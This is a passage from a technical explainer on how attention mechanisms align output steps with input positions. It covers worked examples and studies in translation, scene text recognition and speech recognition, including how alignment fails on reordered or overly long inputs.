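Even if the attention scores don't depend on the input words, the decoder can identify the word at the selected position from the context vector, which contains that position's input component as well as its temporal one. The output layer has a readout vector for each output word, and the word's score is the dot product of its readout vector with the context vector. Aitken and colleagues found that the readout vector for "1" points in the same direction as the input component of "A", and likewise for the other pairs. The readout vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal to the temporal components, which hardly affect the choice of word.

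An encoder state's temporal component determines when the decoder selects it, and its input component determines which word the decoder then writes, so the two roles don't conflict. In the recurrent model, the output layer also uses the decoder state, but this adds almost the same amount to the score of every word except the end marker.

### A worked example on a circle

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose the temporal components of the encoder and decoder lie on the same circle, move by 15 degrees per step and have a squared length of 30. Two vectors k steps apart then have the dot product 30 cos(15k°). For an output step in the middle of a 20-word input, the weights are as follows.

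| Distance from the correct position | Score | exp(score − 30) | Weight of each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 1.000 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 28.98 | 0.360 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 25.98 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 21.21 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The correct position gets more than half the weight, and nearly all the rest goes to its two neighbours. The length of the vectors controls how sharp the peak is. With a squared length of 60, the correct position would get 0.79 of the weight.

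The decoder can find the right word from this blend. In the trained networks, the input components of the three words point to the corners of a triangle. If they have length 1 and the triangle is equilateral, each readout has a dot product of 1 with its own word and −0.5 with the other two. In the worst case, the correct position holds A and every position around it holds C, so the input component of the context vector is 0.57 χ_A + 0.43 χ_C. The translation of A scores highest, at about 0.35, compared with about 0.15 for the translation of C and −0.5 for that of B.

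Twenty-four steps of 15 degrees make a full circle, so position 25 has the same vector as position 1. At the first output step of a 25-word input, both positions would get a weight of 0.36. Training on inputs of up to 20 words would not reveal this problem, because 20 positions cover only 285 degrees.

### Reversed output, and what the task must satisfy

Aitken and colleagues also trained both models to write the translations in reverse order. The hidden states had the same structure as before, except that one of the two paths ran the other way. The decoder's first temporal component matched the encoder's last, the second matched the second to last, and so on.

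Flipping one path is enough if all inputs have the same length. If the length T varies, output step s must point at position T + 1 − s, which depends on T. At step 2, a 19-word input requires a higher score for position 18 than for position 19, while a 20-word input requires the opposite. The two numbers μ_2 · μ_18 and μ_2 · μ_19 are fixed, so they cannot meet both requirements. A decoder that reverses inputs of different lengths therefore needs some information about the length. The recurrent decoder could get it from the last encoder state, which is its starting point.

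In general, time-step alignment works if one average attention matrix fits every sample, so the offset between an output step and the input position it needs must not vary with the input. The offset can be nonzero. If every output began three words late, training could rotate the decoder's circle by three steps. But if the correct position were s for half the inputs and s + 1 for the other half, the decoder would have to use the same row of weights for both and could at best blend the two positions. English–French translation satisfies the condition only roughly. Sorting letters violates it completely, and the temporal product was negligible in networks trained to sort.

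The alignment can depend only on the time step even when the inputs vary widely. In the one-to-one task, more than three billion inputs of length 20 are possible, and all of them have the same attention matrix.

### Location scores in translation

In these experiments, training could have made the scores depend on the words. Other models restrict the scores in advance. The location-based function of Luong and colleagues replaces the encoder state with a learned vector w_t for each position:

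a_st = w_t · h_s

Splitting h_s as before gives three products, of which w_t · μ_s depends only on the time step. The other two let the weights vary with what the decoder state contains about the sentence. None of the three can respond directly to the word at position t. The model also ignores words beyond its maximum length.

On English–German translation, the location-based model scored 18.1 BLEU, and a model with dot-product attention scored 18.6. The difference was clearer for rare words. Both models wrote a placeholder for words outside their vocabulary, and Luong and colleagues replaced each placeholder by using the attention weights to find the corresponding source word. This raised the dot-product model's score by 1.9 points but the location-based model's by only 1.2. They concluded that the location-based function does not learn good alignments.

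They also measured alignment error on 508 sentence pairs with known word links, where 0 means perfect agreement. The location-based model had an error of 0.39. Another of their models considered only the source words within ten positions of the current output step and used content-based scores to choose among them. Its error was 0.34 and its BLEU score was 18.6. For English and German, the time step gives a useful first guess, but finding the exact word also requires content. The result also depended on the score function, because the same window trained poorly with a plain dot product.

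### Text recognisers that query by character index

Text in a photograph, such as a shop sign, has a fixed reading order. The fifth output character is always the fifth character in the image, although its pixel position varies with the font and layout. A recogniser can therefore use the character index as its query, as long as the encoder's vectors encode which character they belong to.

Ordinary attention decoders already track the step number to some extent. Yue, Kuang and colleagues (2020), in *RobustScanner*, analysed the decoder states that a recurrent text recogniser used as queries. The first query was identical for every image, yet the decoder found the first character. For five-character words, a linear function of the query explained 95.6% of the variance in the step number on test data. Queries from the same step were also more alike than queries from different steps, even when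 the characters differed. This difference shrank later in the word, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the growing influence of the characters already read.

That influence is harmful if the earlier characters don't help predict the next one. The team created 500 clean images of random letters and digits. A decoder with ordinary queries read 46.8% of them correctly, while one that used a learned vector for each character index read 83.4%. Part of this gain came from an additional module that helps the encoder count characters; without it, the index-based decoder read 68.0%.

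The experiment also shows that a query that depends only on the time step relies on encoder vectors that depend on the input. The counting module runs a recurrent network along each row of the image features. When Yue and colleagues replaced it with sine and cosine encodings of the horizontal pixel position, accuracy on the random text fell to 49.0%. A pixel coordinate does not show how many characters come before it.

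On real words, the index alone was usually slightly less accurate than ordinary queries. It scored lower on five of six standard test sets, including one of street-view images (84.4% against 88.3%). Many of those images are blurred or noisy, so knowing the earlier characters helps. The full RobustScanner combines both kinds of query with a learned gate. It scored higher than either version alone on five of the six sets and read 81.2% of the random text correctly.

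Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate Scene Text Recognition with Semantic Reasoning Networks*, put the index into the additive score:

a_st = vᵀ tanh(W o_s + U h_t)

Here o_s, a learned vector for character index s, replaces the previous decoder state. No score depends on an earlier output, so the model can compute the weights for all characters at once. On the standard sets of short words, adding the index changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points. Yu and colleagues explain that attention can learn the reading order from the data without the index.

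The difference was much larger on non-Latin text lines of more than ten characters. The index-based model read 77.5% of the characters correctly, compared with 59.8% for a step-by-step attention decoder with the same image encoder. It took 137 milliseconds per image, while the step-by-step decoder took 487. Yu and colleagues think the step-by-step decoder did worse because its errors accumulate: a wrong character changes the next query, which can shift attention to the wrong place.

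A newer paper, *FlexReader* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reports a contrary result. It compared several kinds of decoder, using the same image encoder and six-layer Transformer architecture for each. On text of more than sixteen characters, a decoder that predicts all characters in one pass was 67.6% accurate, and one that predicts them in turn was 72.4% accurate. The parallel decoder took about 7 milliseconds and the sequential one 193. But the sequential decoder can also use earlier characters to predict the next one, so the gap in accuracy does not measure the quality of the alignment alone. The two studies also used different scripts and decoders. Whether parallel decoding is more accurate on long text seems to depend on what it is compared with.

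Index-based queries limit the number of characters a model can read. Yu and colleagues allowed 25 characters, or 50 for long lines, and Yue and colleagues allowed 36. Raisi and Zelek (2026) point out in *Out-of-Length Scene Text Recognition* that most text recognisers have such a limit and are trained almost entirely on images with at most 25 characters. *LISTER* (2023) avoids absolute indices and finds each character from its neighbour.

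An alignment error is also hard to repair. Yu and colleagues' model has a second stage that corrects characters using the rest of the word. This stage can replace a wrong character but cannot insert a missing one or remove an extra one.

### Encoders that do the aligning

The speech recognisers in *Aligner-Encoders* (Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2025) take this division of labour further, because their decoder has no attention. It reads token s from encoder position s, which is equivalent to using a fixed attention matrix with a weight of 1 on position s at step s and 0 everywhere else. A small recurrent network summarises the tokens written so far, and another layer combines this summary with the encoder vector to predict the next token. Decoding stops when the model predicts an end marker. The training loss uses only as many encoder vectors as there are tokens.

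In speech, a token's position in the audio does not depend only on the time step. The fifth token may begin after one second in one recording and after three in another, depending on the speaker and the pauses. The alignment still depends on the input, but the encoder now performs it by moving information between positions before decoding starts.

Stooke and colleagues saw this happen in an encoder with 17 layers. In layer 4, each position attended mostly to nearby positions. In layers 14 and 15, the first positions attended to points spread across the whole recording, in the order of the text. For a transcript of 12 tokens, exactly 12 positions did so. All attention heads in these two layers showed the same pattern on every recording they examined.

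To check that the information moves, the researchers froze the lower layers of the trained encoder and trained a different kind of recogniser, a transducer, on top of them. The transducer steps through the encoder's vectors in order and shows where it finds each token. The researchers repeated this with more and more frozen layers and found that the information moved from its original place in the recording to the front of the sequence within a single layer.

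The table compares three recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks with an easier and a harder test set. The first two result columns give the word error rate, and the last gives the estimated decoding time for a typical case, excluding the encoder.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder | 2.4% | 5.5% | 850 ms |
| Transducer | 2.1% | 4.6% | 76 ms |
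| Aligner-Encoder | 2.3% | 5.1% | 19 ms |

The Aligner-Encoder is faster than the attention decoder because it does not search the whole recording for every token. It is faster than the transducer because it takes one step per token and skips the audio frames in between. Without the summary of earlier tokens, the model still did well on short voice searches but much worse on LibriSpeech.

Stooke and colleagues also trained a model on reversed audio with the text in its normal order. It performed about as well as the normal model on recordings within the training length, and its self-attention showed the reversed alignment. A score based only on μ_s · μ_t could not handle the varying lengths of these recordings, but self-attention can because every encoder position has access to the whole recording.

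The encoder's training data limits how well it can align. On recordings of more than 21 seconds from the easier test set, a model trained mostly on shorter recordings had an error rate of 28.0%. Adding longer examples to the training data reduced the rate to 2.9%. The architecture also needs at least as many encoder vectors as output tokens. This is rarely a problem in speech, but translating into a longer sentence would require changing the model.

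*Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR* examines how much the remaining errors have to do with alignment. Its Aligner-Encoder had error rates of 3.9% and 6.4% on the two LibriSpeech test sets. With an attention band around the known alignment during both training and testing, the error rates fell to 1.2% and 2.9%. A much cruder band, which assumed that the tokens were evenly spaced over the recording, gave 2.3% and 5.3%. This band used only the number of tokens and the length of the recording, so a simple time-step rule helped considerably once it was scaled to the correct length.

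Both bands require information from the correct transcript, so neither is available in practice. The precise band also reveals roughly when each token occurs, which may make the token itself easier to recognise. The improvement is therefore an upper limit on what better alignment could achieve. Using the precise band early in training and then gradually removing it gave error rates of 3.5% and 5.9%. The evenly spaced band brought no lasting improvement when removed in the same way.

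## How does attention follow a changed word order, and where does it fail?

"The field" becomes "le champ" in French, and "the green field" becomes "le champ vert". The second output word is "champ" both times, but it translates the second input word in one phrase and the third in the other. The temporal product μ_s · μ_t is the same for both inputs, so another part of the score must account for the different alignment. Aitken and colleagues first studied this on a task in which only a few words change the order.

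### Commands that are almost in order

The task, extended SCAN (eSCAN), builds on SCAN, a collection of simple commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The network translates each command into a sequence of actions. Aitken and colleagues kept six words, "run", "walk", "jump", "and", "left" and "twice", and separated the commands with full stops.

| Input | Output | Change in the alignment |
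|---|---|---|
| run . jump . | RUN . JUMP . | none |
| run and jump . | RUN JUMP . | "and" has no output, so later words lie one position further ahead in the input |
| run twice . | RUN RUN . | the second RUN needs the word before "twice" |
| run left . | LTURN RUN . | two words swap places |

They left out commands that combine two rules, such as "jump left twice", and joined the remaining 90 into inputs of up to twenty words. Their recurrent and attention-only models both got at least 98% of the output words right. The test inputs came from the same generator as the training inputs, so this accuracy does not show whether the models could apply the rules in new combinations. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) notes that standard encoder-decoders handle a random split of the original SCAN almost perfectly, but fail on longer sequences and on commands they have seen only in isolation.

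Aitken and colleagues compared the absolute sizes of the nine products in the largest alignment scores. In both models, μ_s · μ_t accounted for more than 77% of the total, and adding μ_s · χ_x and μ_s · Δh_t raised the share to more than 87%. These three products all contain the decoder's temporal component, μ_s, and sum to μ_s · h_t. The decoder therefore contributes little more than its step number, and most of the adjustment to a particular input comes from the encoder states.

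### How "and", "twice" and "left" change the scores

Part of the adjustment is the same for every input. After one "and", output step s corresponds to input position s + 1, and after two, to s + 2, so the average offset grows along the sequence. Aitken and colleagues calculated this average from the training data and found that the peak of μ_s · μ_t follows it closely.

An average offset is wrong for many inputs, such as one without any "and". The other two products, μ_s · χ_x and μ_s · Δh_t, can correct it because they depend on the input word. In the attention-only model, their sum is negative for "and", which has no output. This lowers the score of "and", so the decoder tends to skip it.

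The same model uses a negative term for "twice". The next table illustrates this with made-up numbers for output step 2 of "run twice .", where the decoder should write the second RUN.

| Input word | μ_s · μ_t | Word-dependent terms | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0.844 |
| twice | 30 | −5 | 25 | 0.042 |
| . | 26 | 0 | 26 | 0.114 |

The −5 shifts most of the weight from "twice", which would otherwise receive 0.87, to the position with the second-highest temporal product. Training has made this the verb's position, just before "twice".

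The percentages above need careful reading because a product that contributes little to the largest score can still decide where the attention goes. In this example, the temporal product supplies the whole score of "run", but "run" has the largest score because of the term on "twice".

The recurrent model solves the problem in its encoder, whose state at "twice" retains the verb it has already read. After subtracting the temporal component, Aitken and colleagues found three clusters of states for "twice", one for each possible verb. Each cluster lies close to the states of its verb, so the decoder receives similar states for "run twice" and "run run". It can therefore output RUN while attending to "twice". Successive output words in this model tend to attend to the same encoder state at the end of a command.

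The attention score for "left" must be high at one step and low at the next. In "run left .", the decoder first writes LTURN, which requires position 2, and then RUN, which requires position 1. The word-dependent terms for "left" are negative when the decoder step equals the position of "left", and they increase when "left" is further ahead. For a given decoder step, μ_s · χ_left is the same wherever "left" appears, so the dependence on distance must come from μ_s · Δh_t. This means "left" affects the encoder state somewhat differently at each position.

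### From French to sorting

Aitken and colleagues then trained both models to translate English sentences of up to fifteen words into French. Some of the earlier structure remained. For example, the readout vectors for "la", "le" and "les" all had their largest dot product with the input component of "the". The French sentences were about 20% longer than the English ones on average, so the peak of μ_s · μ_t fell gradually behind the output step. At that ratio, output step 12 corresponds to about input position 10.

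The offset also varies more from sentence to sentence at later output steps. There, the temporal product falls off more slowly around its peak, so other terms can more easily move the attention away from the average position. None of the nine products dominated the scores overall. The product μ_s · μ_t was the largest only in the recurrent model, and only early in the sentence.

Aitken and colleagues also measured how much the encoder states changed. They collected all the states for a given word and calculated how much of their variance disappeared when they subtracted the temporal component.

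| Model | eSCAN | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 90% | 8% |
| Attention-only | 95% | 25% |

In the recurrent model, the variance that remains in translation can come from the surrounding words. But the attention-only model's encoder states depend only on the word and its position, so for a given word, all the variance must come from position, including the 75% that remains. Position still matters in translation, but its effect varies from word to word, and a single average path no longer describes it.

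At the opposite extreme, when the task is to sort letters alphabetically, the temporal product is negligible and the largest contribution comes from Δh_s · χ_x, the decoder's delta component multiplied by the encoder's input component. Since χ_x depends only on the letter, this product gives a letter such as D the same score wherever it appears in the input. The decoder's delta component has to indicate which letter comes next. The temporal component cannot do this, because the third letter in alphabetical order differs between inputs.

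### A Transformer that reorders by position labels

These findings describe correlations inside trained networks. Aitken and colleagues did not remove the negative term for "twice" to see whether the output changed. They repeated the zero-input test on eSCAN, where the resulting states differed from the temporal components by 11% to 21% of their length on average, but this does not test the word-dependent terms. Their models also had one attention head and no self-attention, so a full Transformer may reorder words differently.

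Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced one way attention follows a changed word order and tested it by intervention. Their encoder-decoder Transformer has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight heads in each layer. Each input contains definitions and a question. For example, the definitions might be "A = red", "B = blue", "D = pink" and "A S D = pink red", which shows that S swaps two items. The correct answer to the question "B S A" is then "red blue". The definitions change between inputs, so the model has to work out the order from each input. It reached 98% accuracy on new combinations.

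For this example, the mechanism works as follows:

1. In the encoder, the A in the definitions attends to the A in the question and picks up its position there, which is third. B picks up the label "first".
2. The word "red" attends to A and takes over the label "third", while "blue" takes over "first" from B.
3. In the definition of S, "pink" attends to D, the third item on the left-hand side, and also receives a label meaning "third".
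4. At the first output step, a cross-attention head attends to "pink", the first item on the right-hand side, and passes its label to the decoder.
5. A cross-attention head in the next layer looks for an encoder state whose question label matches. It finds "red", which the decoder writes.

At the second step, the right-hand item is "red". The definition of S labels it "first", and its match in the question is "blue". The last cross-attention head compares positions, but the input's content determined which label the encoder attached to each word. Self-attention makes this possible, and it makes content-based and location-based attention harder to distinguish.

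When Tang and colleagues disabled the heads that perform the first step, along with a similar head, the position labels disappeared from the head that performs the second step. Disabling the second group of heads disrupted the labels in the keys of the final cross-attention head. They also edited the model's internal activations, and its behaviour changed as expected from the mechanism. These results are causal evidence, but they come from a small model and an artificial task with short answers.

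### Can a fixed alignment translate?

Attention weights for related languages are concentrated near the diagonal, so perhaps a translation model could choose where to attend without looking at the words. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) tested this in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* by replacing learned attention with fixed bell curves and training the rest of the Transformer as usual. In self-attention, each curve is centred on the current position or one of its neighbours. The central position gets a weight of 0.40, the two beside it get 0.24 each, and the next two get 0.054 each.

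Cross-attention must also handle source and target sentences of different lengths. You et al. calculated γ, the average source length divided by the average target length, and centred the curves for output position i near γi − 1, γi and γi + 1. For English into Japanese, the average lengths are 22.9 and 16.0 tokens, so γ is about 1.43 and the tenth output token always attends to the region around input position 14.

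The table gives BLEU scores. One English–German row uses a small dataset and the other uses a large one. In the last column, self-attention is fixed and the decoder has a single learned cross-attention head, in its final layer.

| Languages | Training pairs | All learned | Fixed self-attention | Fixed self- and cross-attention | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small | 0.20 million | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
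| English–Japanese | 0.22 million | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English–Romanian | 0.61 million | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German, large | 4.50 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 10.49 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing the self-attention made little difference, lowering scores by at most 1.2 points. Fixing the cross-attention as well lowered them by a further 3.5 to 10.1 points. A single learned cross-attention head recovered much of that loss. On the small datasets, where the standard model has twenty cross-attention heads, one learned head raised the English–Japanese score from 10.6 to 18.5. The decoder needs an alignment that depends on the sentence, but it can work with far fewer heads than usual.

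The location-based model of Luong and colleagues came much closer to dot-product attention, but its weights, unlike the fixed curves, could differ between sentences of the same length.

The damage may also depend on how much the languages differ in word order. Fixed cross-attention removed 49% of the remaining score for English–Japanese and only 9% for English–French, but the French model was larger and trained on almost fifty times as much data. Such differences in scale matter, as the two English–German rows had a loss of 30% on the small dataset and 17% on the large one. The fairest comparison is between Japanese and the small German dataset, which are similar in size and used the same architecture, and the loss was still considerably larger for Japanese. This fits an effect of word order, although the two languages differ from English in other ways too.

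Fixed cross-attention can also fail without reordering. If a translation is unusually long, or has an extra word near the beginning, all the later words move away from their expected positions. The experiment shows that a fixed alignment makes translations worse, but it does not separate the effect of reordering from the effect of such shifts. On the large German dataset, the loss in quality grew with sentence length, which either could explain. On the small dataset, it also grew with the share of words whose decoder self-attention peaked at least two positions away in the standard model, but that share measures distance within the output, not reordering between the languages.

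You et al. gave the models pairs of German translations, one correct and one with a deliberate mistake. When the mistake was a missing "nicht" ("not"), the standard model scored the correct version higher in 94.0% of cases, and the model with fixed cross-attention did so in 83.2%. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 87.5% and 82.5%, and the gap was wider when the two words were further apart. The fixed model did better than the standard one when the mistake was an inserted "kein" ("no").

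### Source word order in the encoder states

Word order can also cause problems before cross-attention begins. In a standard Transformer, each encoder state mostly represents the word at its own position. The third state for "a big cat" represents "cat", while the third state for the Spanish "un gato grande" represents "grande" ("big"). In *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020) suspected that this makes it harder to translate between languages that the model has never seen paired. They trained their models only on translations into and out of English.

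The encoder's residual connections help tie each encoder state to the input word at the same position, because they add each layer's input to its output at that position. Liu and colleagues removed one such connection, around the self-attention in a middle layer. On one set of European Parliament texts, the average BLEU score for unseen language pairs rose from 8.2 to 26.7, while the average for pairs seen in training fell only from 35.6 to 35.4. A simple classifier could identify a word's position from its encoder state 85.1% of the time in the original model and 22.5% in the modified one.

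The change therefore weakened the link to the source order and improved the translations. But the original model often produced English instead of the requested language, which lowers BLEU regardless of word order. A form of dropout that blanks the same vector entries at every position also raised the score, from 8.2 to 25.1, with all residual connections in place. Liu and colleagues had expected this dropout to make the model less dependent on particular word orders. Even so, we can't tell from the size of the gain how many of the original errors were alignment errors.

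The score on familiar pairs is nearly unchanged, so cross-attention can apparently work well even if the encoder states no longer correspond closely to the words at the same positions.

### Supplying the correct alignment

If a bad alignment causes errors, supplying the correct one should remove them. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, using a task with eight lookup tables. Each table converts every three-digit binary string into another. In their example, the input is "001 t2 t1" and the correct output is "001 000 011". The network has to copy 001, look it up in table t2 to get 000, and then look up 000 in table t1 to get 011.

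Recurrent networks with ordinary attention learned the training examples almost perfectly, but their average accuracy on held-out examples never exceeded 30%. Hupkes and colleagues then added the loss −log α_r, described earlier, which penalizes attention to the wrong position. Networks trained with this loss were nearly perfect on new inputs to familiar pairs of tables and did well on pairs absent from training. They did slightly worse with tables they had seen only on their own. Sharpening the attention weights without specifying the correct positions did not bring a similar improvement.

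In another experiment, the researchers replaced the computed weights with the correct ones. The networks then almost always reached perfect accuracy, both on the lookup tables and on a second task in which each input symbol produces three output symbols. This is strong evidence that the alignment was the main obstacle. But guidance may also affect the rest of the network. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) reports that guided networks are more modular, with small groups of neurons performing specific functions.

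The correct alignment in both tasks runs from left to right, so the unguided networks failed even though no reordering was required. The clearest evidence on reordering is still Snell and colleagues' comparison between copying and applying a fixed permutation, where the order alone accounted for the difference in results, at least for that architecture and length.

### Reordering in speech translation

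Natural sentences can't be controlled as cleanly, but researchers can sort them by how much the words move. Lines drawn between the corresponding words in "green field" and "champ vert" cross once. In *Overcoming Non-monotonicity in Transducer-based Streaming Generation*, Ma, Feng and Zhang (2024) used the number of crossings to divide an English–Spanish test set into three equal groups: sentences with at most one crossing, those with two to six, and those with more than six.

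The study compared a standard transducer with one that also had attention over the audio received so far. A standard transducer has little access to audio it has already passed, so it should have trouble when a translation needs an earlier word. The added attention raised the English–Spanish score by 0.75 BLEU on average. With most settings, it helped more in the two groups with more crossings.

The exception occurred when the model received the audio in pieces of only 320 milliseconds, and sentences with few crossings benefited most. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model had too little chance to wait for the words it needed. The experiment varied the model but only grouped the sentences by their number of crossings. Longer sentences have room for more crossings, so length may explain part of the pattern.

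Looking back also doesn't help if the relevant word has not arrived yet. Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM*, give an English sentence that ends with "United Nations". The Korean translation needs the corresponding word earlier, so the system has to hold back its output until the speaker has finished. The paper also reports that the English phrases corresponding to a single phrase in the other language had a median length of three words for Korean and two for French, and a 90th percentile of nine and four, respectively.

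When Parcollet and colleagues taught their model when to write by aligning individual words, it tended to start too early. Encouraging that model to wait longer made its translations worse. They attribute this to alignments that placed some translated words before the matching audio. Aligning whole phrases gave better results. Their model is a language model that receives audio and text in one sequence, so these errors come from the timing of the output, not from cross-attention weights.

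Translating before the end of a sentence lowers quality more in some languages than in others. Chen, Xue and colleagues measured this on recorded conversations in *Do LLMs Need Architectural Changes for Simultaneous Speech Translation?* (2026), again with a model that has no separate cross-attention. The scores below come from COMETKiwi, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation. In the streaming condition, the model receives audio four seconds at a time and cannot change what it has already shown to the user.

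| English into | Complete recording | Streaming | Streaming after additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.31 | 67.97 | 68.62 |
| German | 69.01 | 68.34 | 69.37 |
| Chinese | 67.44 | 66.24 | 68.98 |
| Japanese | 72.41 | 69.46 | 73.42 |

Streaming lowered the Japanese score by 2.95 points and the Spanish score by only 0.34. The model and recordings were the same in the first two conditions, so the restricted access to later audio caused the drop. Word order is a plausible explanation for the difference between the languages, but the table alone does not prove it.

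For the additional training, a second language model generated partial translations that would remain valid as the sentence continued. It could postpone a translation for up to three pieces of audio. Scores rose by 3.96 points for Japanese and 0.65 for Spanish, which again fits the expected effect of reordering. But the retrained model also scored higher than the original did with complete recordings, so the new examples must have improved more than its ability to wait.

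Translators can avoid some reordering by choosing a different sentence structure. Doi, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order in English-Japanese Simultaneous Interpretation*, examined Japanese translations that follow the English order chunk by chunk, and identified grammatical structures that make this difficult. A system can therefore use the same approach to need fewer distant alignments, but in some sentences they are hard to avoid.

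Cross-attention can also fail badly on speech when the word order stays the same. Parcollet and colleagues tested a model that waits for more audio whenever its attention peaks near the end of what it has received. When they added five seconds of quiet background sound before each recording, the model's English-to-French score on COMET, a quality measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.832 to 0.604 because it produced text with no basis in the speech.

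## Why does the alignment break on inputs longer than those in training?

Attention made translation models much better on long sentences, but it can still fail when an input is longer than any in the training data. This failure is easy to see in speech, where a recording of a few seconds already has hundreds of frames (short slices of audio, each described by one vector) and researchers can make inputs as long as they like by joining recordings.

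### A content-based model that tracked its location

Chorowski and colleagues ran this test in 2015 on TIMIT, a set of spoken English sentences that mostly last less than five seconds. The network had to transcribe the phonemes, the individual speech sounds. TIMIT also includes the location of every phoneme in the audio, so the team knew where the attention should have been.

The baseline in "Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition" combined a recurrent encoder with the additive score from translation. This score is purely content-based, so the researchers expected it to confuse similar sounds in different parts of a recording. To their surprise, the attention moved steadily from left to right, even in an utterance that contained the same sounds twice, and the phoneme error rate was 18.7%. They wanted to know how the network told the repetitions apart.

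The researchers built longer recordings by joining up to fifteen test utterances, either copies of one or different ones, with 0.05 seconds of silence between them. They forced the decoder to output the correct phonemes, so that its errors could not affect the alignment, and examined only the attention. A phoneme counted as correctly aligned if 90% of its attention weight fell within its true time span, extended by 20 frames on each side.

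The baseline handled inputs of up to about 120 phonemes when they repeated one utterance and about 150 when they combined different utterances. On longer recordings, it aligned roughly the first 40 phonemes, then jumped to the end and cycled over the last 10.

Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the baseline had learned to track its approximate absolute location in the recording. A network that only compared sounds would confuse similar sounds anywhere in the recording, so nothing would draw its attention to the end in particular. A content-based score can follow position if the hidden states contain it, and recurrent networks can count their steps. Like the vectors in the circle example, such a count is reliable only over the range that training covered. The team suggested that the tracker saturates beyond that range, which sends the attention to the end of the recording.

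They inferred the tracker from the network's behaviour and did not isolate it in the hidden states, but another of their experiments supports the idea. They gave the baseline seven repetitions of the phrase "Michael colored" and restricted its attention to a window of 75 frames on either side of where it had last focused. The window was wider than the phrase, so it also included sounds from neighbouring copies. The first two repetitions were aligned cleanly, but from the third on, a second streak of attention ran parallel to the correct one, on the same sounds in another copy. The content is equally ambiguous in all seven copies, so something else must have kept attention on the correct copy during the first two, and this could have been a location signal that works only near the start of a recording.

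### Adding the previous weights to the score

If the network needs location, the model can supply it in a form that doesn't wear out. Location-aware attention gives the score access to the previous step's attention weights. It first convolves them with a set of learned filters F, which means that it slides each filter along the weights and takes a weighted sum at every position:

f_s = F ∗ α_{s−1}

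The result f_st is a short vector that describes how the previous weights were distributed around position t. It enters the additive score as one more term:

a_st = vᵀ tanh(W h_{s−1} + U h_t + G f_st + b)

Training sets the filters along with the matrices W, U and G and the vectors v and b. Chorowski and colleagues used ten filters, each 201 frames wide.

For example, suppose the previous step put all its weight on frame 300, and one filter adds up the weights of the ten frames before the current one. Its output is 1 for frames 301 to 310 and 0 everywhere else. If training has made this feature raise the score, those ten frames get a boost, and the content term determines how they rank against each other. The filter works the same way at frame 3,000, so the network doesn't have to track how far into the recording it is.

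On the normal test utterances, this reduced the error rate from 18.7% to 18.0%. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid further reduced it to 17.6%. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so one high-scoring frame could no longer take nearly all the weight.

The location-aware network could align joined recordings of up to about 200 phonemes. When it failed, it failed on almost every phoneme, including those at the start, and its attention no longer selected particular frames. Chorowski and colleagues attributed this to the number of irrelevant frames. Every frame gets a positive weight, and in a long recording these small weights add up and leave little for the correct frame. Consistent with this explanation, the network did slightly better on repeated copies of one utterance than on a series of different utterances. With copies, misplaced weight at least falls on relevant sounds.

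The team then sharpened the attention after training, either by multiplying the scores by a constant or by keeping only the frames with the highest scores. This helped the location-aware network but had little effect on the baseline, which suggests that the two networks failed for different reasons. In the location-aware network, the correct frames probably still had the highest scores but were outweighed by the other frames combined. The baseline had its highest scores in the wrong place, which sharpening cannot correct.

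Restricting attention to a window around its last focus helped both networks in the forced test, and with it the location-aware one aligned nearly all the recordings. When the networks had to produce the phonemes themselves, the baseline failed on long recordings even with a narrow window. The location-aware networks could transcribe recordings of up to eleven joined utterances. With a window of 150 frames on each side, their error rate was about 20%, only slightly higher than on single utterances.

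Sharpening can also increase errors on normal utterances. Keeping only the highest-weighted frame raised the location-aware network's error rate from 18.0% to 22.3%, while the window left it unchanged.

### Recordings of several minutes

Joined sentences are an artificial test, and researchers took some years to compare such models on real long recordings. In *A Comparison of End-to-End Models for Long-Form Speech Recognition* (2019), Chiu, Han and colleagues trained several recognisers on 125,000 hours of speech from YouTube, with no utterance longer than about 17 seconds. The test videos lasted two to nine minutes, and the researchers first cut them at silences into pieces lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes.

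| Model | Cut at silences only | Pieces of at most 30 s | Pieces of at most 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 67.1% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Transducer | 12.0% | 13.1% | 13.2% |

The table gives word error rates. With pieces of at most 16 seconds, which is within the training range, the two models were almost equally accurate. The attention model made more errors when pieces could be up to 30 seconds long, and the longest pieces ruined its transcripts. The transducer, which steps through the encoder's vectors in order, improved slightly with more context. Both models had the same encoder design and training data, so a recurrent encoder of this kind can evidently handle long audio, and the problem is in how the decoder uses the encoder's output.

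Of the attention model's 67.1 percentage points of error, 63.2 were deletions. The model transcribed part of a piece and left out the rest. Jumping to the end, as in the TIMIT experiment, would cause this, but so would stopping too early, and the error counts do not show which occurred.

Chiu and colleagues also tested attention mechanisms that can only move forwards. Three still had error rates between 49.4% and 61.8%. A fourth, based on the sliding bell curves that Graves used for handwriting, had a rate of 18.8%. Preventing attention from moving backwards is therefore not enough, because it can still skip ahead or stop.

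### Finding the order from the edges of a segment

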